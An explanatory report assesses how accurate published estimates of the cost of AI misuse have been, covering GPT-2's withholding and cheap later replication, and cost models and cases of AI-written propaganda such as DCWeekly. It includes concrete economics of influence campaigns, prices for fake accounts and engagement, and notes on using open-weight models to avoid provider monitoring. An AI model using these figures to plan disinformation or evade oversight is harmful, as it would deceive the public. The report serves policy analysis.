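# How accurate published estimates of the cost and feasibility of AI misuse have been

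## What a misuse cost estimate claims, and how it can be checked

A misuse cost estimate is a figure for what someone would have to pay to do harm with an AI system. Researchers, companies and commentators have published such figures since 2019 for phishing emails, software exploits, propaganda campaigns and the surveillance of whole populations. The figures influence policy. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that worry about malicious use motivates positions on how widely to release AI models, how strictly to regulate them and whether to stop building stronger ones.

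Two estimates that look alike can rest on very different work. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) estimated that breaking into software through an already published flaw costs $8.80. They ran the attacks on test copies of real software and recorded what the runs consumed and how many worked. In his 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that having AI look at every security camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He calculated this by multiplying a number of cameras by a frame rate and a price, without running any tests.

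The $8.80 is therefore a demonstrated cost, measured in an experiment, and the $30 billion is a projected cost, calculated for something nobody has yet done. Many publications mix the two. Fang and colleagues compared their measured $8.80 with $25 for a human expert, which they calculated by assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour.

### Tokens and prices

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens. Models also process images as tokens. Providers publish prices per million tokens, usually with a higher price for output (what the model writes) than for input (what it reads).

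Even a single model has several prices. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A faster mode costs twice as much, while input that the provider has stored from an earlier request costs $0.20 per million tokens. Prices vary far more across the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) records input prices from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, and a median that fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026.

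The number of tokens is just as hard to estimate. Many models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI bills those tokens as output. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more for the same job.

Some estimates are based on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect companies that rent out such models to charge little more than the hardware costs them, because any rival can offer the same model. People who run a model on their own machines pay no list price, and their cost depends on the hardware and on technical choices such as number precision and batching. They also avoid the provider's monitoring, which makes it harder to find out later what attackers did.

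### The arithmetic behind the figures

Nearly all published estimates are versions of one identity:

total cost = (units of work × tokens per unit × price per token ÷ success rate) + labour + everything else

A unit of work is one email, one attempted break-in or one camera frame. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal version. If each attempt costs C and succeeds independently with probability R, the expected number of attempts up to the first success is R + 2(1 − R)R + 3(1 − R)²R + … = 1/R, so the expected cost per success is C/R. Fang and colleagues' runs cost $3.52 on average and 40% of them worked, so the expected cost per success was $8.80.

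Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption. A 40% success rate could mean that each attempt has a 40% chance of working on any target, in which case retrying always makes sense. It could also mean that the first attempt works on 40% of targets and no attempt works on the rest, so money spent on retries is wasted. The two cases have the same average success rate but very different costs for an attacker who cares about one particular target.

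A cost estimate also depends on what counts as success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports tests of AI models on 507 ordinary business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at about 13 cents. When the researchers instead divided the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of tasks a model completed all 20 times, GPT-5.6-sol dropped to third and GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. Cost per success is enough for a scammer who needs one reply in a thousand, but a government that wants surveillance without gaps needs something closer to the stricter measure.

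An invented example shows how errors in the identity's inputs change the estimated cost. A dishonest seller wants 10,000 fake product reviews. Each draft takes 2,000 tokens at $5 per million, and half the drafts are usable, so the seller needs 20,000 drafts and pays $200 for tokens. A helper sorts 200 drafts an hour for $10 an hour, which adds $1,000, and the accounts that post the reviews cost $800. The first row below shows this plan, and each later row changes one assumption.

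| Actual situation | Tokens | Labour | Accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $200 | $1,000 | $800 | $2,000 |
| The seller needs 20,000 reviews | $400 | $2,000 | $1,600 | $4,000 |
| Each draft takes 10,000 tokens | $1,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $2,800 |
| Tokens cost $0.50 per million | $20 | $1,000 | $800 | $1,820 |
| Only 5% of drafts are usable | $2,000 | $10,000 | $800 | $12,800 |

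A tenfold error in the price changes the total by 9%, while the same error in the success rate multiplies it by more than six, because somebody has to read the bad drafts as well as pay for them.

Errors in the token bill multiply, so three factors that are each three times too low make the bill 27 times too low. Independent errors partly cancel, though. If four factors are each typically off by a factor of three and their errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about nine (3 raised to the square root of 4), compared with 81 in the worst case. The errors don't cancel when an author errs in the same direction on every assumption, as someone who wants to raise alarm or calm it may do.

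### Cost and feasibility

A cost claim is about dollars, while a feasibility claim is about whether a given actor can carry out the misuse at all. Goldstein and Sastry separate such questions in their framework, considering first whether a system can do a harmful task even once, then how well and how cheaply it does it, and finally whether anyone uses it that way. The cost identity bears on feasibility only when the success rate is zero. The cost per success is then infinite, as Erol and colleagues note, and lower token prices don't change that.

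A cost estimate can therefore be correct even when a feasibility claim based on it is wrong. The $8.80 figure applied to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, working from a published description of the flaw. The nine other models that Fang and colleagues tested never succeeded, and without the description GPT-4 exploited only 7% of the flaws. It would be wrong to conclude from the figure that anyone with $8.80 could break into any system.

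Anthropic sends many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, so an attacker who pays Fable 5.2's list price does not necessarily get answers from Fable 5.2. People who seek biological or chemical weapons may also lack equipment or regulated ingredients, which a laboratory protocol costing a few cents in tokens does not supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls it difficult to assess how far such material barriers still hold them back.

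The distinction between cost and feasibility also matters in risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes models that use the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year and the probability that an attempt succeeds. Cheaper attacks mostly let existing actors try more often, whereas a change in feasibility adds new actors. If nobody attempts an attack without AI, the numbers of actors and attempts start at zero, so a percentage can't express how much AI increases them.

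### Three ways to check an estimate

The error factor is the published estimate divided by the later cost of the same task. A factor above 1 means the estimate was too high. An error factor means little unless its author states which costs it covers, because "the same task" can be costed in different ways. Suppose the seller had published only the $200 token bill, and token prices then fell tenfold. The error factor would be 10 against the new token bill of $20, making the estimate much too high, but 0.11 against the full cost of $1,820, making it much too low.

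One way to get the later cost is a re-pricing check, which recalculates the old estimate at later prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that list prices fell 600-fold, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, which works out at about fourfold a year. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also far better than GPT-3, so this comparison understates how quickly the price of a fixed ability fell. Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the price of reaching a given score on standard tests, multiplying the tokens that models used by the cheapest available prices. They found that it fell about five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At that rate, an estimate that was exactly right when published has an error factor of 25 to 100 two years later, so the error factor reflects the estimate's age as much as the estimator's skill.

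The rate at which costs fall also varies by task. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. Re-pricing an old estimate with the newest model may therefore make the task more expensive. A fair comparison uses the cheapest model that can still do the task, and someone has to test that it can. Re-pricing also leaves the original estimates for labour and "everything else" unchanged.

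A dated forecast is easier to test because it can be compared with what has happened by that date. Patel's essay predicts that the cost of processing the cameras would drop to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. Few misuse estimates include forecasts like this. Long-range forecasts in general also have a poor record. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 of them from 16 papers, and in most of the papers, fewer than half of the forecasts were right.

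Forecasts of harm are also hard to check because a warning can change the outcome it predicts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. If no novice succeeds, the fear may have been mistaken or the safeguards may have worked, and the absence of an attack is not enough to tell which.

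The remaining check, real use, compares an estimate with what attackers or governments have done. This is the most direct evidence but the hardest to interpret. Criminals don't publish accounts of their attacks, so investigators can sometimes establish that an attacker used AI but seldom what the attacker paid or how many attempts failed. The known cases come from AI companies' monitoring, journalists and incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry warn that if undetected cases differ systematically from detected ones, conclusions drawn from the detected ones will be biased. Such a difference seems likely, since careful attackers are harder to catch and users of open-weight models can work without a provider monitoring them.

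Aggregate statistics do not show whether a misuse cost estimate is accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a recorded rise in cyberattacks could come from AI or from better detection. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) found that published estimates of yearly losses ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Its own estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even if AI increased losses by a fifth, or $100 billion a year, the increase would be smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate.

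The result of a check against real use also depends on when it is made. Security researchers expected criminals to take up generative AI as soon as ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds little concrete evidence of it before early 2024. By the second half of that year, the share of malicious emails written by AI had doubled. A check in the summer of 2023 would have made the warnings look unfounded. The misuse that occurs also sometimes differs from the misuse people feared. Goldstein and Sastry recall that American analysts in the 1980s worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

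### Which estimates can be compared

An estimate can be checked in these ways only if its author published a number and explained the method, and if later evidence bears on it. The cases compared in the following sections meet those conditions. They exclude assessments that governments classify or companies keep internal, attackers' own budgets, and the many warnings published without a figure. Later evidence is uneven across harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which draws on media-reported incidents up to August 2026, rates the evidence as strong for fraud and cyberattacks, but the evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of AI models and expert judgement. Estimates about fraud can therefore be publicly shown to be wrong, while estimates about rare disasters may stay unresolved for years. Striking estimates are also probably rechecked more often than others, so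 the typical error among checked estimates may differ from the typical error among all estimates.

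## GPT-2: the cost of rebuilding a withheld model

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI withheld these parameters, along with the training code and data, and released a much smaller model instead. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement, listed the malicious uses OpenAI could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. It said that such technology was making disinformation campaigns cheaper, but gave no figure.

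OpenAI's plan to withhold GPT-2 depended on the model being hard to copy. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some researchers could rebuild it and publish the result. It expected withholding the original to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. In May 2019 it announced a "staged release" of larger versions over time, and published a model with 345 million parameters. By then it believed many others could already train an equally capable model.

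### What a copy cost in 2019

OpenAI's announcement did not include the cost of training, so outsiders estimated it. One early guess, in the online discussion *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?*, was $2,048 an hour, based on 256 of Google's TPUs (processors designed for AI) at $8 an hour each. The true number of TPUs was 32, so the guess was eight times too high, probably because the eight cores inside each device were counted separately.

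Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that training GPT-2 cost $12,902 to $43,008. They assumed one week of training, a time that OpenAI's researchers had mentioned on Reddit. The upper figure is 32 TPUs × 168 hours × $8 an hour. The lower one uses $2.40 an hour, the rate for machines that the cloud provider may take back at any moment.

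In May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that could both write and detect fake news. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported spending $25,000 on training and $10,000 on data, which they considered easily within reach of real adversaries. The training figure was based on a cheaper TPU rate, and at $8 an hour per TPU it would have been about $83,000.

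In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, published a copy of the full-size model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 and notes that slower methods would have cost considerably less. The $50,000 is an estimate of what the computing was worth, because Google provided it through a research programme. Measured against that figure, Strubell and colleagues' upper estimate has an error factor of 0.86 and their lower one 0.26, which is a good result for a calculation based on a remark on Reddit.

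These figures cover a single successful training run, but developers usually need many runs to find settings that work. In *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, Sharir, Peleg and Shoham (2020) estimated that one run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model of a different type would cost $80,000, and that trying two configurations ten times each would cost $1.6 million. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs in the logs of one of their own projects. Renting the computing for all of them would have cost $103,000 to $350,000, compared with at most $175 for training one model.

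Gokaslan and Cohen avoided much of this search by adapting Grover's code and leaving its settings almost unchanged. Copying was cheap partly because other researchers had already done the expensive work and published it. Replication still took patience. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt, complains bitterly about Google's confusing documentation and TensorFlow's error reporting.

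### How long the barrier lasted

Six months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the first public copy. The barrier was lower for well-equipped research groups. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None of the groups had published a full-size model. Grover's developers and the software company Hugging Face had chosen to follow OpenAI's example and release only smaller ones.

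For part of those six months, such a model stayed off the internet because a handful of organisations showed restraint, not because training cost too much. The $50,000 cost was never much for a government or a well-funded political campaign. It could deter a hobbyist or a small spammer, but only until somebody published a copy. After that, anyone could download the model and pay only to run it. OpenAI was right that withholding would limit the *initial* set of organisations, but the limit did not last long.

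### Whether the feared harm came

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, writing that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had come across discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

This evidence covers only nine months, and the full-size copy had been public for less than three of them. Criminals were slow to take up ChatGPT, so a check in November 2019 may have come too early. But would-be propagandists had had a close substitute since August, when OpenAI released a 774-million-parameter version. Readers in a Cornell University survey rated that version's text 6.72 out of 10 for credibility and the full model's 6.91.

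GPT-2 was also awkward to use, because someone had to read its output and throw much of it away. OpenAI found that getting a good sample took a few tries. About half of the samples were reasonable on familiar topics, and results were worse on technical ones. In another Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, but a person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples first. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once such models wrote more reliably.

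The public record up to November 2019 does not show the mass-produced disinformation and spam that OpenAI feared. Later cases of AI-written propaganda that involved stronger models are weak evidence of whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

### The rehearsal defence

OpenAI's defence does not depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous. In February 2019 the company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. By November other developers had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 had lost most of its protective value. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give developers of more powerful future models a test case of a complete staged release. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, supported the company on similar grounds, arguing that AI research can only progress sustainably if developers consider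 how people might misuse what they release.

Some researchers dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI had wrongly assumed copying required rare expertise, as two students had just shown, and that secrecy also hurt defenders, because the models that write fake text are the best tools for detecting it. OpenAI's own detector weakens the second argument: it caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which the company considered too inaccurate to use alone.

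A rehearsal can also justify restricting almost any model, however harmless, because the danger always lies with a later one. Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement, came to share part of this worry. In 2024 he warned against using imagined future risks to justify current policy, in remarks the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Clark still stood by the announcement's call for governments to monitor AI more systematically.

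### From $43,000 to $40

If developers withhold stronger models to buy time, it matters how fast the cost of rebuilding them falls. There are seven years of data on this for GPT-2, although nobody has needed to rebuild it since 2019. The figures below show how the cost barrier to obtaining a model of that quality would have shrunk if everyone had kept their copies private.

Most of the data comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, who has repeatedly trained models to GPT-2's level and published the code. He did all his runs on a rented machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

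| Date | Training run | Hours × hourly price | Cost | Test of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 168 × $256 | $43,008 | (the original) |
| August 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | not stated | about $50,000 | prediction of text |
| July 2024 | Karpathy's llm.c | 24 × $28 | $672 | HellaSwag |
| January 2026 | Karpathy's nanochat | 3.04 × $24 | $73 | CORE |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 1.65 × $24 | $40 | CORE |

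The $672 figure appears in Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), and the hourly price is in 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Karpathy announced the $73 run in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026). RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists the 1.65-hour record of 14 March 2026. Apidog, a software company, gives the cost of the record run as $48, but that was the cost of a two-hour run earlier in the month.

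The cost fell 64-fold up to July 2024, or a little more than twofold a year, and then another 17-fold in 20 months. Much of the acceleration probably came from greater interest in the problem. Few people had a reason to train a GPT-2 as cheaply as possible in 2021, but in January 2026 Karpathy set up a public leaderboard for the fastest run. Over the whole period the cost fell about 2.7-fold a year. That is slower than the five- to tenfold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for the price of *using* a model of fixed ability, although they measured a shorter and more recent period.

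The $40 also excludes labour. Many of nanochat's improvements came from a related contest to train a smaller version of GPT-2. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors in that contest. Rebuilding GPT-2 also requires a suitable computer. *nanochat d24 base champion* describes a model trained on a single consumer graphics card that reached about 59% of GPT-2's score.

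### Where the savings came from

The savings since 2024 are easier to break down because the type of chip stayed the same. The rental price fell from $28 to $24 an hour, a factor of 1.2. Training time fell from 24 hours to 1.65, a factor of 14.5, because of better software, training methods and data.

nanochat's *Leaderboard* records the most recent steps. In February 2026 Karpathy switched most of the calculation to 8-bit numbers, which made each training step faster but slightly less effective, for a net saving of 4.3%. Processing more text per step saved another 5%. A better dataset cut the time by 27% in March, and changes that an autonomous AI research system had found cut it by a further 11%. Lower precision thus contributed little at this stage.

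The earlier, 64-fold fall in cost is harder to divide among its causes. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware, 3 to needing fewer calculations and the remaining 2.25 or so to using the chips more efficiently. His hardware factor combines a chip that is 4.7 times as fast with a rental price 2.3 times lower. The speed he uses for that chip, the H100, applies to 8-bit calculations (or to 16-bit ones under favourable conditions). The H100's ordinary 16-bit speed is about half that, which would reduce the hardware factor to about 5.5 and raise the remainder to about 4. Gundlach warns that his inputs could be off by a factor of four, partly because OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training data.

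In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) roughly guesses that the fall in cost of about 600-fold up to January 2026 combines a factor of 6 from hardware prices, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from technical optimisation and 8 from better data. Other estimates vary widely, and METR cites figures of 707-fold and about 75-fold for the gain in efficiency since 2019. The total fall in cost is therefore much better established than how much each cause contributed.

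### What "as good as GPT-2" means

The total depends on the test used to judge quality, and that test has changed. Gokaslan and Cohen compared how well their model and GPT-2 predicted text and found similar results on most datasets. Karpathy's 2024 model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, though he cautioned that his evaluations were not comprehensive. Since January 2026 he has used CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, on which GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

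CORE scores vary by chance. When Karpathy repeated one record-setting run seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven models scored below GPT-2. The 1.65-hour model scored 0.2626, which beat GPT-2 by less than the difference between the highest and lowest of those seven scores.

The contest that METR studied is a stricter comparison, since every entrant must reach the same accuracy in predicting the same text on the same hardware. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a factor of 31. This supports Karpathy's figures showing a rapid recent fall in costs, though the contest's model is less than a tenth the size of his.

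None of these tests measures how convincingly a model writes fake news and spam, which was OpenAI's concern in 2019. Byrnes suspects that much of nanochat's CORE score comes from training on educational text, which suits questions about knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, which may be better preparation for imitating a news site or an angry commenter. A $40 model that equals GPT-2 on CORE could be better or worse than GPT-2 at writing propaganda, and only a test with human readers, like Cornell's, would show which.

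## Propaganda written by language models

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it warned that such models were making disinformation cheaper but did not estimate by how much. Researchers disagreed about whether the models would save propagandists any money, because people paid to write fake posts earn very little. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, tried to settle the question for short social media posts by comparing the cost of three methods: people write everything, a model writes drafts that people review, or a model works alone.

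### Musser's cost model

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars. Musser took both numbers from job advertisements and press reports about Russian "troll farms", organisations that pay staff to post under false identities. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. He drew values at random from these ranges and got an average cost of $0.44 per post, with a range of $0.06 to $1.91.

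That average combines two very different employers. In 2022, Cyber Front Z offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 20 to 25 comments an hour, so a comment cost 6 to 14 cents. The Internet Research Agency advertised jobs at $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2014 and 2015 and expected only 5 to 6.25 tweets an hour from staff who ran Twitter accounts, so a tweet cost 46 cents to $1.91. A propagandist who can hire people on Cyber Front Z's terms has much less to gain from AI than one would expect from the $0.44.

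For drafts that people review, Musser added three quantities. The speed-up α is how many times faster a person can prompt for and check a draft than write a post. The usable share p is the proportion of drafts good enough to post, perhaps after a light edit. The inference cost IC is the cost of running the model for one draft. Checking a draft costs w/(αL), and a reviewer needs 1/p drafts on average to find a usable one. Reviewing drafts is therefore cheaper than writing posts when

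(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

If a writer earns $5 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour, each post costs 50 cents. If checking is five times as fast as writing, each draft costs 10 cents to check. When half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 20 cents plus a little for tokens. When only one draft in five is usable, checking alone costs 50 cents per usable post, so using the model saves nothing.

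Musser had no data on how fast propagandists review drafts, so he assumed that reviewing a draft is 2 to 10 times faster than writing one, based on studies of programmers who accept or reject code that an AI model suggests. On average, the model began to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable. This threshold is the time to review a draft as a fraction of the time to write one, plus the model's cost per draft as a fraction of the wages for writing one. Over Musser's ranges, the first fraction averages about 0.20 and the second about 0.04, so the threshold depends mostly on the reviewer's time.

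If 75% of drafts were usable, the model would cut the cost of a post by more than two thirds and save about $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts, with a 95% interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few campaigns are that big. The data that Twitter released on covert campaigns between October 2018 and December 2021 had long gaps, but in it only accounts linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted more than 10 million tweets.

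### What cheaper tokens change

In 2023, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. Musser assumed 40 tokens per post, so 10 million posts would take 400 million tokens. Small models have since sold for $0.40 per million output tokens. The table applies both prices to Musser's average labour costs.

| How the 10 million posts are made | At $60 per million tokens | At $0.40 per million tokens |
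|---|---|---|
| People write every post | $4.4 million | $4.4 million |
| People review drafts, 75% usable | $1.21 million | $1.18 million |
| Nobody reviews the drafts | $24,000 | $160 |

With reviewers, the campaign needs 13.3 million drafts, and reviewing each one costs about 9 cents in labor. A 150-fold fall in the token price lowers the total cost by less than 3%, while removing the reviewers lowers it 50-fold even at the 2023 token price. The $24,000 estimate for tokens alone has an error factor of 150, and the estimate for a reviewed campaign has an error factor of 1.03.

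These token costs leave out the prompts. If each prompt is ten times as long as the post and input tokens cost half as much as output tokens, the total is six times as high, or $144,000 at the 2023 price and $960 at the later one. Musser's range for the inference cost, 0.06 to 2.4 cents per post, is wide enough to cover that increase. The cost also depends on the model. Claude Fable 5.2, at $40 per million output tokens, would write the same posts for $16,000 excluding prompts, not much less than GPT-4 in 2023, but writing tweets doesn't require one of the strongest models on sale.

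Musser varied one assumption at a time to test how much each mattered. The break-even share depended almost entirely on α, and the savings depended mainly on wages and writing speed. None of his main results depended heavily on the inference cost, so his conclusions still hold despite the fall in prices, but only for propagandists who review what they post. Musser expected most to do so, because consistency and quality matter to most campaigns, but he thought full automation could already work for campaigns that only aim to distract people.

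### Campaigns without reviewers

In August 2023, an anonymous developer using the name Nea Paw presented CounterCloud, a system designed to run a whole influence operation without people. It collected articles from outlets such as the Russian state media RT and Sputnik, wrote rebuttals, credited them to invented journalists and added fake reader comments. *Hacking Reality* (Banias, 2023), the outline of a conference talk about the project, describes a "gatekeeper" module that chose which articles to answer.

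Dhaka Tribune's *It takes only $400 to develop AI bot machines* (2023), which carries a report by the magazine Wired, puts the total cost at about $400. The security consultancy PGI reports $400 a month for two months, which would make $800. For that money the developer got about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day, as well as pictures.

The sum leaves out labour. PGI mentions two engineers, and if each earned $5,000 a month, their two months of work would cost $20,000, or 25 to 50 times the published figure. A later operator could reuse the software and avoid most of this cost. The $400 also excludes the cost of reaching an audience, because Paw showed the material to Wired without posting it publicly. The often-repeated claim that the output was convincing 90% of the time was a subjective judgement. Renée DiResta, who studied information campaigns at Stanford University, found the articles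 fairly convincing. She told Wired that getting fake content widely shared is hard, although an operator can pay influential users to share it.

Better evidence comes from DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it was part of a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. On 20 September, the site stopped copying articles word for word and began rewriting them with a language model. The researchers could date the change because one of that day's articles included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

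After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The comparison excludes the two months before the switch, when the site had slowed down, because including them would have exaggerated the effect. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as how many people they employed, and had no information on what the articles cost to produce.

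To find out whether quality suffered, the researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the site seemed equally credible in both periods. With so few articles, all on one subject, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of quality.

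The DCWeekly case differs from Musser's model because the site had never paid people to write most of its articles. It had copied them from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and replaced the source's name with its own. Copying costs almost nothing, so the language model can't have saved much money on writing. But it let the operators draw on a wider range of sources, including Fox News and untranslated Russian media, and give the articles the slant they wanted.

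DCWeekly's operators also didn't review articles carefully before publishing them. Some published articles still contained the model's notes to its user, such as a reminder that the tone was critical of US support for Ukraine. Musser had already noted Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message. At least some propagandists thus accepted embarrassing mistakes to publish faster, so their costs were closer to the bottom row of the table than to the middle one.

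But Wack and colleagues think the rewritten articles served mainly to make DCWeekly look genuine, and the articles were probably not what made the site effective. Its purpose was to spread more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. The best known claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it.

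### Whether states need their own models

Musser also asked whether a government would save money by training its own language model for propaganda. In his example, a propagandist can adapt an existing open-weight model for $600, and 85% of its drafts are usable. Training a new model costs $4.6 million, based on an estimate of what GPT-3 cost, and all of its drafts are usable. The new model pays for itself only after about 410 million posts. He cites an estimate that the Chinese government produces 448 million posts a year, but officials in many separate offices write them, and no single office would gain enough to pay for the training.

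Better open-weight models have since strengthened this conclusion. A custom model saves money because reviewers reject fewer drafts. The saving per post is proportional to 1/p for the open-weight model minus 1/p for the custom one, where p is the share of drafts that are usable. If p for the open-weight model is 95% instead of 85%, the custom model has to produce about 1.4 billion posts to pay for itself. Training has also become cheaper, but open-weight models are free to download.

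The known operators adapted free models, as Musser expected. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, investigated a network of similar websites that it calls CopyCop. The American it named as DCWeekly's reported owner denied that the newer sites were part of a Russian operation. By September 2025, Recorded Future (2025) had found evidence that CopyCop generated text with its own uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who claimed that teams in one province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The evidence is incomplete, because a government that trained a propaganda model in secret would be hard to detect.

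Free models also limit what AI companies can achieve by banning propagandists. Musser assumed that each ban takes up half an hour to two hours of someone's time. If the only alternative is writing by hand, a company has to catch about 4% of individual outputs before the propagandist gives up on its model. If an open-weight model works 90% as well, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign. ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a report on that campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

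### What an audience costs

Musser's model covers only the cost of writing, and he warned that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more. Prices for fake accounts and fake engagement are unusually well documented, because researchers for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia buy both every year or two to test how well platforms remove them.

In autumn 2025, the researchers behind *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) bought 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares for non-political posts on seven platforms. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered them. The researchers put the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a euro cent per item. They give the same total for a separate advertising test, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. However, their ten cryptocurrency payments came to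 about $230, which supports a figure of this size.

Fake accounts are cheap too. One cost 1.3 cents on X, 0.8 cents on Instagram and 71.5 cents on the Russian network VKontakte. OpenAI found a campaign in Argentina whose instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. If accounts on X posted at that rate for five weeks before X removed them, 10 million posts would take about 14,000 accounts, which would cost roughly €190, about the same as the tokens. This underestimates the cost, because X removed 82% of the fake accounts within five weeks, so some would make fewer posts.

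A propagandist can therefore produce millions of posts and make them look popular for very little money. But the accounts that deliver bought likes are not people whose opinions can change, so the likes help only if they lead real users to pay attention to a post or the platform's recommendation system to promote it. Reaching people more directly costs more. In the advertising test, €130 bought 206,234 views, or €0.63 per thousand, through advertising accounts that the researchers had acquired on the black market. At that rate, showing each of 10 million posts to 100 people would cost about €630,000, thousands of times the $160 cost of the tokens. The adverts also received only about one like per thousand views.

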